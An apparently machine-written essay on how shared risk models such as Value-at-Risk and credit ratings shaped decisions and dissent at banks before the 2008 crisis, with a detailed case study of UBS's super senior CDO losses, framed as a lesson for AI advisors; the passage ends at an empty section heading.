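# Shared risk models and internal dissent before the 2008 financial crisis, and what the record implies for AI advisors

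## What the banks held, how they measured risk, and what counts as suppressed dissent

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 began with defaults on American home loans and nearly brought down several of the world's largest banks. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses at $1.4 trillion. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2011) pointed out in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* that the largest category, $290 billion, came from a type of security unfamiliar to many people outside finance, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO) built out of mortgage securities.

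Most large banks, rating agencies and regulators relied on the same few quantitative models to judge such holdings. One explanation of the crisis is that reliance on these models suppressed dissent from people inside the firms who saw the danger. This explanation matters beyond banking because companies and governments now consult a small number of AI models before making decisions. It may be wrong, or true of only some firms. Testing it requires knowing what the banks owned, how they measured risk, and what suppressed dissent would look like in the records.

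### From home loans to super seniors

To turn mortgages into securities, a bank sells a pool of them to a separate legal vehicle. The vehicle pays with money it raises from investors, who receive a claim on the borrowers' payments. The claims are divided into layers, called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche absorbs the losses until nothing is left of it, then the tranche above it does, and so on. Investors in the lowest tranche earn the highest interest rate because they take losses first, and investors in the top tranche earn the lowest.

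A $100 million pool of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit histories, might have a lowest tranche of $4 million. The next $4 million would be rated BBB, close to the bottom of investment grade. The next $15 million would have better ratings, and the top $77 million would have the highest rating, AAA. Real deals looked much like this. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, calculated that losses of 8% would on average wipe out the BBB bonds of a subprime pool, while AAA holders would lose nothing until losses reached 23%. The usual loss forecasts in early 2007 were 3% to 5%.

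BBB tranches were harder to sell than AAA tranches, so Wall Street turned to the CDO, a security that pools loans or bonds and pays its investors in a fixed order of priority. CDOs bought the BBB tranches of many mortgage deals and cut the new pool into tranches again. A Credit Suisse banker told a conference, "So we created the investor," as quoted in *The CDO Machine* (2011), a chapter by the official US inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC).

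Now let a CDO buy the $4 million BBB tranche from each of 25 such pools, $100 million in all, and let its top $75 million carry a AAA rating. Six of the 25 tranches can fail completely, at a cost of $24 million, and the top layer is still whole. The picture changes if all the pools do a little worse at the same time:

| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on each $4m BBB tranche | Loss on the $100m CDO | Loss on the CDO's $75m top layer |
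|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | none | none |
| 5% | $1m | $25m | none |
| 6% | $2m | $50m | $25m |
| 8% | $4m | $100m | $75m |

As losses rise from 5% to 8%, the AAA-rated top layer goes from untouched to worthless, while the AAA tranches of the original mortgage deals lose nothing.

So the safety of a CDO depended on whether its mortgage pools would suffer losses together. The rating agencies estimated this mainly with the Gaussian copula, a family of models that uses normal distributions and a correlation figure to calculate how likely many borrowers are to default together. For securities of the same type, the two leading agencies used a correlation of about 0.3, where 0 means no connection and 1 means moving in step. But MacKenzie explains that each pool already held loans from all over the country, so combining pools added little diversification. Cordell and colleagues count 727 of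 these CDOs, with $641 billion issued between 1999 and 2007, and estimate the write-downs at $420 billion.

Banks kept much of the top layer themselves. It got the name "super senior" in a J.P. Morgan deal known as Bistro, which covered $9.7 billion of loans. The bank sold investors only $700 million of the risk because it thought losses beyond that were too unlikely to be worth paying anyone to bear, as MacKenzie recounted in the London Review of Books in 2009. The remaining $9 billion sat above a tranche that itself had Moody's top rating, Aaa.

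In mortgage CDOs, the super senior layer typically made up more than half of the total and paid only about a quarter of a percentage point a year over the benchmark interest rate. Outside investors mostly didn't want it at that price. Paying them more would have left too little for the tranches below, so firms with large CDO businesses, such as Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, ended up holding most of what they made. Capital rules also encouraged banks to hold these tranches, at least in the United States, where the Recourse Rule reduced the capital required against the highest-rated CDO tranches (Miller 2023, *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*). A bank with $10 billion of super seniors earned roughly $25 million a year over the benchmark rate and could lose billions.

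### What a Value-at-Risk figure leaves out

Banks most often measured the risk of their trading positions with Value-at-Risk (VaR), which J.P. Morgan popularised in the 1990s. VaR estimates the loss that a portfolio will not exceed over a set period with a set probability, such as 99% over one day.

A $1 billion portfolio with a daily volatility of 1% has daily returns with a standard deviation of $10 million. If those returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) around zero, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days. The 99% one-day VaR is therefore 2.33 × $10 million, or about $23 million. The bank should expect to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year. Under the bell curve, the average loss on those days is about $27 million, only a little more than the VaR.

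For other portfolios, VaR can miss large, rare losses. Suppose a position earns $1 million on 99.5% of days and loses $500 million on the other 0.5%. Its VaR at the 99% level shows no loss, because the large loss occurs on fewer than 1% of days. Yet the position loses an average of about $1.5 million a day (0.995 × $1 million − 0.005 × $500 million). If a bank raises the confidence level from 99% to 99.6%, the VaR jumps from nothing to $500 million. If the days are independent, a trader has about a 29% chance of getting through a year of 250 trading days without a loss and collecting a bonus on $250 million of profit.

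Traders found such positions in practice. Till Guldimann, who led the J.P. Morgan team that devised VaR, called them "asymmetric risk positions" in *Risk Mismanagement*, by the journalist Joe Nocera (2009). He said that once banks began to reward managers for profits at low measured risk, managers loaded up on contracts with small, steady gains and very rare, huge losses.

Checking VaR against actual losses does not catch the problem either. In *Risk Management Failures* (2008), the finance professor René Stulz describes a firm with a 99% one-day VaR of $100 million. Its risk management is excellent by the standard statistical tests because its losses exceed that figure on one day in 100, the expected rate, but on that day it loses $10 billion.

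A super senior holding carried much the same risk as the $500 million position, but the risk was harder to measure because nobody had yet seen a day of large losses. Banks estimated VaR from recent prices, and the prices of AAA mortgage securities had hardly moved. A one-day VaR also assumes that the bank can sell or hedge within a day, which banks often could not do in 2007.

### Risk officers, limits, stress tests and ratings

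Banks employed risk officers, who are supposed to be independent of the people taking the risks. They approved or refused transactions, reported the bank's exposures and set risk limits, which are ceilings on measured risk for a desk or the whole firm. They also ran stress tests, which calculate what the firm would lose in a specified bad scenario. A stress test can cover events that are absent from recent data, but somebody has to choose the scenario, and others can dispute that choice. Stulz asks why, if property experts think a sharp fall in house prices unlikely, a firm would listen to a risk manager who wants to spend a lot of money finding out what such a fall would cost.

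Credit ratings let people avoid such arguments. They reduced a complicated security to a grade that an investor could compare with any other bond's, and many institutions had rules about which grades they could hold. MacKenzie cites a survey in which 74% of US fund managers were subject to a minimum-rating requirement.

An essay by an anonymous bank risk manager, which CFO reprinted from *The Economist* in August 2008, describes how one bank managed these risks. The bank set limits for each rating category and otherwise left the trading desks alone. Risk officers approved CDO deals on condition that the desk sold every tranche below investment grade, and they let it keep the AAA and super senior tranches. The market-risk department regarded CDOs as a credit matter, while the credit-risk department regarded them as market risk because they were held among the trading positions. The risk manager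 says that if the risk officers had given a security a lower grade than the agencies did, colleagues would at once have questioned their judgement.

The bank therefore had limits, reports and an independent risk department, but its largest exposure passed through all of them because it was highly rated. This does not establish whether anyone had doubts that went unheard.

### Four fates of a warning

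A warning inside a firm can fail in four ways: nobody sees the problem, someone sees it but says nothing, someone speaks up but is given no weight, or the people in charge understand the warning and overrule it.

Models suppressed dissent only if someone had doubts and a model, or deference to one, kept those doubts from being voiced or heeded. The relevant evidence is therefore warnings that people kept to themselves or that colleagues dismissed. If nobody had doubts, a model may have misled the whole firm, which is serious, but there was no dissent to suppress. If executives understood the danger and went ahead, the decision was theirs, and the warning may even have come from the model.

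**No warning forms.** The best evidence is what people worried about before the crisis. MacKenzie happened to have conducted 29 of his study's 87 interviews with people in the CDO market in 2006 and early 2007. They had concerns, but when those concerns had a focus, it was an exotic corporate product, and mortgage CDOs seemed dull. This evidence is limited because the early interviews were about corporate CDOs in the first place, but trading records support the same conclusion. A Morgan Stanley group that was sceptical about the US mortgage market bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage tranches. To cover the cost of the bet, it took on the risk of $16 billion or more of super senior CDO tranches made largely of the same kind of material, and the bank lost $9 billion on the trade. These traders had no doubts about super seniors to hide, or they would hardly have chosen that way to pay for the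 bet.

**Some dissent is never voiced.** The evidence for it would be private emails, drafts and unreported calculations, but often nothing was written down. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at a rating agency were curious about the correlation between mortgage tranches and tried to estimate it from the underlying mortgages. They got about 0.8, when the usual assumption was close to 0.3. Another of MacKenzie's interviewees said that even 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB tranches unprofitable to build. The specialists never wrote up the result, because mortgage CDOs were not their responsibility and they knew their method was crude. The case is awkward for anyone who blames the shared model, the Gaussian copula, because the specialists used its oldest and simplest version to get their result.

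**The warning gets no weight.** Memos and minutes can show this if they record both the warning and the reply, and if positions then stayed the same or grew. In *This Is the End*, Richard Bookstaber (2007), a risk manager by profession, imagined a meeting where this happens. The risk manager remarks that the desk's CDO inventory has grown from a few billion dollars to $20 billion and then to nearly $40 billion. The traders reply that much of it is AAA and ask whether anyone would object to a pile of AAA corporate bonds. The scene is invented, so it is not evidence about any firm, but it illustrates the kind of reply to look for, in which someone answers a concern by citing a rating or risk figure that does not cover it.

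**The people in charge overrule it.** Signs of this include managers raising a limit after a desk has broken it, setting aside a stress test, or dismissing the person who objected. But a board may raise a limit after honest thought, and employers dismiss people for many reasons. Stulz argues that taking a known risk is not a failure of risk management, because the board and top management decide how much risk the firm should bear. He imagines a fund with a 99% chance of gaining 25% in a year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. Its expected return is 24.05%, so sensible managers might well take the bet. If the true chance of the big loss were 25%, the expected return would be only 1.25% and the bet would be a poor one. An outsider who sees only the 70% loss cannot tell which odds the fund faced.

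### Why testimony after the crisis is weaker evidence

Much of what we know about these firms comes from people who spoke after the losses, and one difficulty with their accounts is hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported that people who knew how an event had turned out judged that outcome more probable than people who did not know, even when told to ignore the outcome. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page that tracks replications, lists one successful replication of the experiment, with 890 participants, and two failures. Bankers seem to have the bias too. In *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance*, Biais and Weber (2009) measured it in 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt and found that the more biased ones performed worse. A risk officer who felt vaguely uneasy in 2006 could sincerely remember that unease in 2009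 as a prediction.

Self-interest is probably the larger difficulty. An executive facing a lawsuit has reason to say that nobody could have known, while a former risk officer looking for work has reason to say that they knew and spoke up. MacKenzie describes banks that routed all contact through their communications departments, interviews with public relations staff in the room, and interviewees who preferred to talk in a café away from the office. Selection would skew the record even if everyone were honest, because journalists and investigators sought out the people who had warned about mortgages and had much less reason to seek out those who gave equally firm warnings about something that never happened.

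Documents from before the summer of 2007 are less affected by hindsight and self-justification than later testimony, although litigants and investigators choose which ones the public sees. Later testimony deserves more weight when a document supports it or when it goes against the speaker's interest. For example, an anonymous risk manager writing in CFO says that traders bullied the risk department, a claim that favors risk managers. The same writer admits, against that interest, that the risk officers should have insisted on selling the AAA tranches too, but didn't because they never believed such assets could fall by more than about 1%.

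## Value-at-Risk becomes the standard measure, and its critics are answered

When Dennis Weatherstone became chairman of J.P. Morgan, he could not tell how much risk the bank as a whole was taking. Each trading desk measured risk by its own method, and nobody could work out whether the risks in shares and bonds cancelled out or added up. Till Guldimann's team took about seven years to develop Value-at-Risk (VaR), which expressed every desk's risk in dollars. By the early 1990s Weatherstone was getting a report at 4:15 each afternoon that listed each desk's profit or loss beside its risk and gave a total for the bank.

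VaR also changed how the bank handled requests for higher trading limits. Before VaR, Guldimann told Nocera, he could only ask around about whether a trader who had reached a limit and wanted a higher one was any good. Once the limits were in VaR, he could compare the trader's profits with the risk behind them. At first, then, VaR replaced gossip and reputation, and a risk officer could cite it when a popular trader wanted more money.

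Clients at J.P. Morgan's 1993 conference asked to buy the system, and in 1994 the bank released the method and the data free of charge as RiskMetrics. Guldimann later wrote that this "made it a market standard". The US Securities and Exchange Commission also required firms to disclose their market risk in numbers, which led even firms that had resisted VaR to adopt it.

In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which used VaR among other models, lost more than $3.5 billion, most of its capital. Aaron Brown, a former risk manager at Morgan Stanley, thought this might end the use of VaR. But Wall Street blamed the fund's managers, and RiskMetrics, by then a separate company, grew from a dozen risk-management clients to more than 600.

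### Banks set their capital with their own models

Regulators require banks to hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. In 1993 the international committee of bank regulators that meets in Basel proposed a standard formula for trading risks. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and in January 1996 the regulators agreed. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) gives the rule:

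The capital charge is the larger of the previous day's VaR and *k* times the average VaR over the last 60 trading days, where *k* is at least 3.

The VaR in this formula covers ten trading days at 99% probability and is calculated from at least one year of prices. Banks could calculate it by multiplying their one-day VaR by the square root of ten, about 3.16. For a $1 billion portfolio with a daily volatility of 1%, the one-day VaR is about $23 million and the ten-day VaR about $74 million. If the VaR stays the same for 60 days, the bank must hold about $221 million.

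VaR is zero for the position that loses $500 million on one day in 200, so multiplying it by three still gives zero. The Committee knew that banks' models generally left out defaults and other sudden events, so it kept a separate charge for risks specific to individual securities. In the United States, the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996) required any bank with significant market risk to measure it with its own VaR model.

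Many banks complained that a multiplier of 3 was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee answered that large price moves are more common than the bell curve implies, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that no model adequately captures exceptional events. It also warned that a short price history from a long calm period could produce a very low risk figure, but it still accepted a minimum of one year.

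The other safeguard was backtesting, in which a bank compares its one-day VaR with what it actually made or lost the next day. Each loss larger than the VaR counts as an exception. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three in 250 trading days, but luck matters, so the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into three zones. The last three columns give the chance of landing in each zone for models that really cover 99%, 98% or 97% of days:

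| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Added to the multiplier | 99% (accurate) | 98% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | nothing | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 0.40 to 0.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model that produces exceptions twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. In the yellow zone, the bank has to prove that its model is sound. This is a real challenge to the model, but it begins only after the losses. According to Stulz, the Swiss bank UBS reported no exceptions in 2006 and 29 in 2007.

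### Taleb and Jorion

The options trader Nassim Taleb attacked VaR in an interview with Derivatives Strategy, *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996). He called it charlatanism because, he said, nobody can estimate the probability of rare events well enough. He also said that a precise figure leads people to run larger positions than they would without one. He compared this to a pilot who crashes because he trusts a faulty altimeter, when without one he would have looked out of the window. He also expected traders to look for gaps in the models. For example, a trader can take a position in two bonds of nearly the same maturity, one against the other, that has very little VaR but is big enough to bankrupt the firm.

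VaR's best-known academic defender was Philippe Jorion, a finance professor in California. Jorion (1996), in *Risk2*, showed that VaR figures contain estimation error but still called VaR "an indispensable tool". Taleb (1997) replied to Jorion's criticisms in *Against Value-at-Risk*. Defenders of VaR had said it would have prevented the losses that bankrupted Orange County, California, in 1994. Taleb answered that the county had borrowed too much, which anyone can see without probabilities, because a 10% fall ruins an investor who has borrowed up to ten times their own money. He wanted risk managers to list bad scenarios and the dollar loss in each, without probabilities.

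Despite the insults, Taleb wrote that he and Jorion agreed on many core points, but that Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods while he wanted to suspend it.

Taleb predicted that VaR would be "the alibi bankers will give shareholders" after a disaster, and wrote that managers feel comfortable making a mistake as long as their competitors are making the same one. If so, a manager who privately doubts the standard measure has a good reason to keep using it, because losses are easier to excuse when everyone else used the same method.

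The altimeter analogy came up again at a 2008 lunch that Nocera attended, this time in defense of VaR. A risk manager said that an altimeter has a margin of error, but pilots know how to allow for it and very few stop using it. Taleb replied that an altimeter's errors follow the bell curve and a market's do not. I think Taleb had the stronger statistical argument, but his earlier claim that a pilot without an altimeter will look out the window is less convincing.

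The people MacKenzie interviewed in the CDO market before the crisis had plenty of experience they could have used to judge the risks themselves, but they found mortgage CDOs dull.

### How a shared limit makes firms sell together

By 2001 the Basel regulators were proposing to extend the use of banks' own models, in a package known as Basel II. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001), in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, urged them to reconsider. One of their objections was that the VaR of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts.

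If three desks each held the $500 million position, each would report a VaR of zero, and a bank that added up their figures would also get zero. But if the three positions are independent, the chance that at least one fails on a given day is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%. That is more than 1%, so the VaR of the three together is $498 million, which is the $500 million loss on one position less the $2 million that the other two earn.

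Their larger objection was that VaR treats market risk like the weather, as something forecasts don't affect, even though prices change when people act on a forecast. Avinash Persaud's *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000) had made a similar argument about investors who follow one another, and Hyun Song Shin, one of Daníelsson's co-authors, worked on models of the effect.

Suppose ten banks each hold $1 billion of the same asset, and each has a one-day VaR limit of $23.3 million. At a daily volatility of 1%, they are at the limit. Then bad news raises volatility to 1.25%. Each bank's VaR rises to about $29 million although nobody has traded, and each has to sell $200 million to get back under the limit. Together the banks are trying to sell $2 billion at once, which pushes the price down and volatility up. If volatility reaches 1.5%, the limit allows each bank only $667 million, and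 they must sell another $1.3 billion between them.

Usually a sharp fall in prices attracts buyers who are more willing to take risks. But if those firms have VaR limits too, the same rise in volatility uses up their capacity to buy. In simulations that Daníelsson and colleagues describe, VaR rules made prices fall further and take longer to recover, and could cause the collapse of a market that would otherwise have survived.

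Nobody in this example has to be wrong or afraid to speak. A trader might tell the whole floor that the price has fallen too far, and the limit would still prevent the desk from buying. The fact that banks act alike is therefore not evidence that anyone inside them kept quiet.

Daníelsson and colleagues cite October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. Many banks and funds had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and they tried to exit those trades at once. The episode shows the danger of a crowded trade, but it is weak evidence against VaR in particular, because much of the selling came from stop-loss orders and hedges.

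Jorion's *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002) argued that the capital rule could not have caused the turmoil of 1998. The selling spiral requires banks to hold similar positions, but the daily trading results of six US commercial banks had an average correlation of only 0.12 between January 1998 and March 2000. The banks also held far more capital than the rule required, and hedge funds and investment banks were not subject to it. Above all, the capital charge was based on a 60-day average, so it rose too slowly to have caused the turmoil. The charge on a fixed holding of US shares peaked only at the end of November, when the crisis was over.

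This is a good answer on the capital rule in 1998, but it is less complete on the limits that firms set for their own desks, which need not use a 60-day average. Banks whose overall results have a low correlation can also still share one large position, as several did with super senior tranches by 2007. Jorion saw the rule's slowness as an advantage, but it also makes the rule poor at giving warning.

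### Whether one number ended discussion

Regulators published VaR's weaknesses in 1996, and traders and professors argued about them for years, so VaR did not end discussion outside the banks. There is less evidence about discussion inside the banks, and much of it comes from interviews that Nocera conducted after the losses.

Stulz gives a reason why a VaR figure could discourage argument. When everyone agrees that a statistical model works well, there is little room to disagree. A forecast that house prices will fall rests on judgement, so anyone can question it, and office politics soon enter the discussion. The person making the forecast therefore has to defend it in a way that someone citing a VaR figure does not. This is a general argument about how firms work, and Stulz gives no example of it happening.

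Nocera found something closer to inattention. Boards heard a VaR figure once or twice a year and thought it sounded good. "People like to have one number they can believe in," a former risk manager told him. Executives forgot that with a 99% VaR of $50 million, they should expect to lose at least $50 million on the worst 1% of days.

Other firms used VaR to start a discussion. Weatherstone, a former trader, treated it as one input to his own judgement. Goldman Sachs considered it alongside daily losses when it decided to cut its mortgage risk. Its chief financial officer, David Viniar, described a mortgage trade whose VaR rose from $1 million to $6 million in a week, from which he concluded that the risk had changed even though the trade had not. He added that VaR works best for assets that are easy to sell and have a long price history, and super seniors had neither advantage.

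Brown went further and said that risk measures showed rising risk in the two years before the crisis, while firms took on more of it. The consultant Marc Groz told Nocera almost the opposite, that VaR missed the danger because it relied on data from calm years. Both can be right, because trading risk was growing and VaR figures across Wall Street rose with it, but the AAA mortgage securities added little to those figures. Where Brown is right, executives ignored a warning from the model, which is the reverse of using a model to silence people.

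Most of the experts Nocera spoke to blamed the way firms used VaR more than the measure itself. Gregg Berman of RiskMetrics called the crisis a failure of management and said, "You can't blame math". His company sold risk models, which gave him an interest in defending them. But Richard Bookstaber, who spent half an hour criticising VaR, said he would use it if someone put a gun to his head and asked what his firm's risk was.

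One way to tell a flaw in VaR from a misuse is to ask whether it would still have misled a bank that calculated and understood it correctly. Even a correct VaR for a super senior tranche in 2006 would have been tiny, which is a flaw in the measure. A manager who understood VaR would have known that the figure held no information about a fall in house prices, and would have asked for a stress test. Treating the small figure as proof of safety and paying bonuses on it were both misuses. The Basel rule makes this distinction less clear, because regulators who had listed VaR's flaws still let banks use it to set capital, so a bank that treated low VaR as low risk was doing much the same as its supervisors.

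Sometimes a firm left a risk out of its risk figure. In the late 1990s the Union Bank of Switzerland was building a system to add up the risks of all its trading desks. One very profitable equity derivatives group used different computers and would have had to change them to join the system. Stulz recounts that top management decided it was more important to let the group keep making money. Soon afterwards the group's losses helped push the bank into the merger that created UBS.

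## UBS: positions that the risk reports did not show

By the summer of 2007, traders at UBS held about $50 billion of super senior CDO tranches that did not appear in the bank's main risk reports. This omission was much larger than the one in the late 1990s, when its predecessor, the Union Bank of Switzerland, left a trading group outside its risk system. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), UBS wrote off about $21.7 billion on the tranches, out of total write-downs of about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. In October 2008 the Swiss government agreed to put CHF 6 billion of capital into the bank. UBS (2010) later told its shareholders that a fund set up by the Swiss central bank had also acquired $39.6 billion of the bank's securities.

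Most of what the public knows about these positions comes from two investigations. UBS gave the report of its own inquiry, some 700 pages long, to the Commission, its regulator, on 4 April 2008 and published a summary of about 50 pages for shareholders two weeks later. UBS's general counsel and internal audit department wrote the full report with help from outside law firms and accountants, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The Commission then questioned the people responsible and agreed with the bank's account. It published 16 pages and kept its full report confidential.

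Both investigators had a stake in the outcome. Internal audit was one of the departments that had failed to raise the alarm, and Peter Kurer, the general counsel who signed the inquiry, became chairman of the bank that spring. The Commission had believed that UBS was well run until the crisis began. A finding that everyone had made an honest mistake suited all of them, though it may still be correct.

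### Why the desk wanted super seniors

In 2005 UBS moved many of its bond specialists into an in-house hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management (DRCM). It then decided to rebuild the same business inside its investment bank and catch up with competitors. The Sunday Telegraph (2008) reported that the New York CDO desk went from nothing to $50 billion of investments between February 2006 and September 2007.

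Like Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, UBS kept super seniors from its own deals, but it also bought others. *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, by the financial journalist Felix Salmon, cites the shareholder report's figure that $20.8 billion of the $50 billion came from third parties.

This was attractive because UBS could borrow cheaply. It had a very high credit rating, and it lent the money to all its trading desks on the same terms, whatever they bought with it. The CDO desk could borrow from the bank, buy a super senior tranche that paid slightly more, and book the difference as profit. This margin was so small that the trade was worth doing only in huge amounts. At the usual margin, $50 billion brings in about $125 million a year, and the write-downs were more than 170 times that amount.

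### How $50 billion left the risk reports

UBS's risk controllers relied on the AAA rating, although the agencies had not allowed for how sensitive CDOs were to defaults. The bank also calculated its risk figures mostly from the previous five years of data, a calm period. Both choices made the VaR of a super senior tranche tiny. UBS had already changed its VaR model in 2004 to follow the price history of mortgage securities more closely. The change lowered the bank's VaR, and UBS explained publicly that this was partly because it now held more of these highly rated assets.

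Then the desk hedged what little risk seemed to be left. For its largest group of super seniors, it bought protection that typically covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Statistics on past price movements indicated that losses would not go beyond that, so the desk treated the positions as fully hedged. With 3% protection, a $1 billion holding works out like this:

| Fall in value | Loss on the holding | Hedge pays | UBS loses |
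|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20m | $20m | nothing |
| 3% | $30m | $30m | nothing |
| 10% | $100m | $30m | $70m |
| 40% | $400m | $30m | $370m |

The bottom row is plausible, since $21.7 billion is 43% of $50 billion. Salmon quotes UBS's estimate that these thinly hedged trades had caused about 63% of the super senior losses by the end of 2007. For other tranches, the desk bought full cover from specialist bond insurers. UBS did not account for how a fall in the CDOs' value would weaken the insurers just when it needed them to pay.

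Senior managers saw mortgage positions only net of hedges. The desk counted 3% protection as full protection, so a $1 billion holding appeared as zero in the reports. The bank also classed the super seniors as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to its VaR. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that this classification removed them from the key internal risk reports. It also meant that they needed little capital.

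A limit on the nominal amount (face value) of the tranches would have worked without any model. If the limit is $10 billion, a desk that holds $10 billion has to stop buying, whatever the rating or the VaR. Most of the business lines had no such limit, and UBS, like many other large banks, thought nominal limits were a poor way to control risk. Risk officers approved CDO deals one at a time and late in the process. For the thinly hedged trades, the approval process began only after the tranches were on the desk's books. The Commission thought a review of the whole strategy as a new line of business might have led to a nominal limit. UBS was preparing such a review in mid-2007 when the market collapsed.

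The investment bank recognised the danger at the end of July 2007, while preparing its second-quarter accounts. The chairman and the group's top executives heard about it on 6 August. In spring 2008, UBS removed its US mortgage exposures from its daily VaR. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, in the trade magazine Risk, quotes the bank's explanation that VaR was not "an appropriate risk control tool" for positions so hard to sell.

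### Whether the risk controllers knew

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the risk controllers shared the traders' assumptions. It found no evidence that they had recognised the risks and deliberately ignored them. Another UBS unit had put spare cash into about $30 billion of securities backed by mortgages and other loans. Both the traders and the controllers believed that UBS could sell these securities within a month at an acceptable price.

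The traders' conduct suggests they felt safe. They added to the super seniors in the second quarter of 2007, and their managers considered asking for higher risk limits to hold more. At the end of May 2007, the bond business drafted a paper that forecast considerable growth in securitisation.

Controllers with doubts had reasons to keep quiet. Many risk specialists had two bosses, one of whom ran the business they were checking. Traders found the checks tedious and pressed for quick decisions, and the Commission noticed a tendency to do the checks as quickly and sparingly as possible. According to AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008), UBS admitted in its shareholder report that the market-risk team had not sufficiently "challenged" the CDO desk as its holdings grew.

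The Commission's finding can't rule out private doubts, which may leave no trace. But a controller who had written down a warning in 2006 would have had strong reason to show it to investigators in 2008. A former finance manager said in The Sunday Telegraph that people inside UBS knew a collapse of the US property market was the bank's most dangerous risk. That testimony is anonymous and came after the losses, and someone could fear for American house prices and still think a super senior tranche was safe. For most of the controllers, the most likely of the four fates is that no warning formed. UBS similarly wrote that its risk specialists had trusted statistical models and ratings too much, and that this had kept them from seeing what was happening in the underlying housing market.

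UBS's executives had a conservative attitude to risk and repeatedly refused the investment bank's requests for higher limits and for loans to heavily indebted companies. After losing a lot of money on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, UBS strongly preferred securities that it thought it could sell easily. This caution worked only on risks that the bank's measures picked up, and it may even have made highly rated securities more attractive. UBS commissioned the historian Tobias Straumann to study the losses. According to Zuberbühler (2014), in *Capital punishment for bankers*, Straumann found that the top managers were prudent in their own eyes and in the eyes of outsiders, but lacked "sound distrust" and independent judgement. Zuberbühler, a former head of the Swiss regulator, adds that the supervisors had not seen the failings in risk management either.

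### Researchers who warned about subprime but not about AAA

The UBS analysts who wrote about mortgage securities for investors were openly worried. They published three periodicals on the market and gave a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" From the start of 2007, their overriding question was whether models could value subprime securities properly or whether investors should go by the ABX, a set of indexes that tracked the market prices of such securities. The bank let them publish this direct challenge to the use of models.

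UBS's traders did not act on colleagues' warnings about subprime mortgages. Risk magazine's *UBS report lists failures in risk management* notes that the CDO and mortgage desks were asking for higher limits in 2007 while the bank's own analysts were warning about subprime. According to BBC News' *UBS admits errors to shareholders* (2008), some senior managers also warned about the US housing market in the second quarter of 2007, but the traders went on buying.

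It is less clear that the desk was ignoring a warning about its own super senior holdings. The analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer and gave no warning about them, so there was no dissent on that point to suppress. A trader could agree with the analysts that 2006 loans were of poor quality and still expect the lower tranches to absorb the losses.

### The remark from internal audit

One department, internal audit, came close to the real problem. While the bank's Group Risk Subcommittee was reviewing the losses at DRCM, which UBS closed in May 2007, internal audit pointed out that defaults can erode the lower tranches of a CDO suddenly and quickly. A AAA rating on a super senior tranche therefore did not mean the same as a AAA rating on a corporate or government bond. This correctly answers the traders in Richard Bookstaber's imagined meeting.

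Neither investigation found any sign that anyone followed up the remark. The subcommittee sensibly asked for an in-depth analysis of whether the investment bank was running the same risks as DRCM, but the results of this "Deep Dive" arrived only after the crisis had begun.

Internal audit's remark was given too little weight, but it was a weak warning, made among other points in a discussion of a different unit's losses. In their many reviews of the investment bank before the crisis, the auditors never warned about subprime securities. They complained repeatedly about the investment bank's computer systems and its process for approving new business, and UBS was slow to fix the systems. There is no evidence that anyone answered the auditors with a VaR figure or told them to drop the subject.

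### Stress tests that nobody wanted to believe

UBS's executives relied mainly on stress tests, which should have been able to show what VaR left out. But the bank based its scenarios on historical statistics, and the actual losses were far larger than those in any scenario. The bank had discarded more severe assumptions as unrealistic.

Here, people may have dismissed a real warning because of a model or the data behind it. A risk analyst may have proposed the harsher figures because she feared a collapse, and colleagues may have rejected them because the data showed nothing so bad. But an analyst may instead have tried several settings and discarded the extreme ones without ever believing in them, in which case nobody dissented. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission does not name the people who proposed or rejected the figures, and it gives no date. It criticizes the bank's governing bodies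 for not challenging the scenarios enough, which suggests too little disagreement at the top more than an argument that someone lost.

### A limit that managers discussed and refused

The worry about the bank's size led to the most action. By 2005 senior managers had noticed how fast UBS's balance sheet, the total of everything it owned, was growing, and they discussed limiting it. In March 2007 the Group Risk Subcommittee rejected, for the time being, a request for hard limits and told the group treasurer to keep working on a system that would charge desks more for funding riskier assets. UBS introduced hard limits in mid-2007, too late to make a difference.

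The people in charge understood this proposal and overruled it, which the Commission considered a legitimate business judgement. They had an alternative in mind, and nobody had told them that $50 billion of the balance sheet was in danger, so they were overruling a concern about growth. Still, a limit would probably have constrained the CDO desk even if nobody ever understood a super senior tranche. UBS did without one partly because it was confident in its existing risk controls, and its models made a crude limit look unnecessary.

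### The risk managers of 2002

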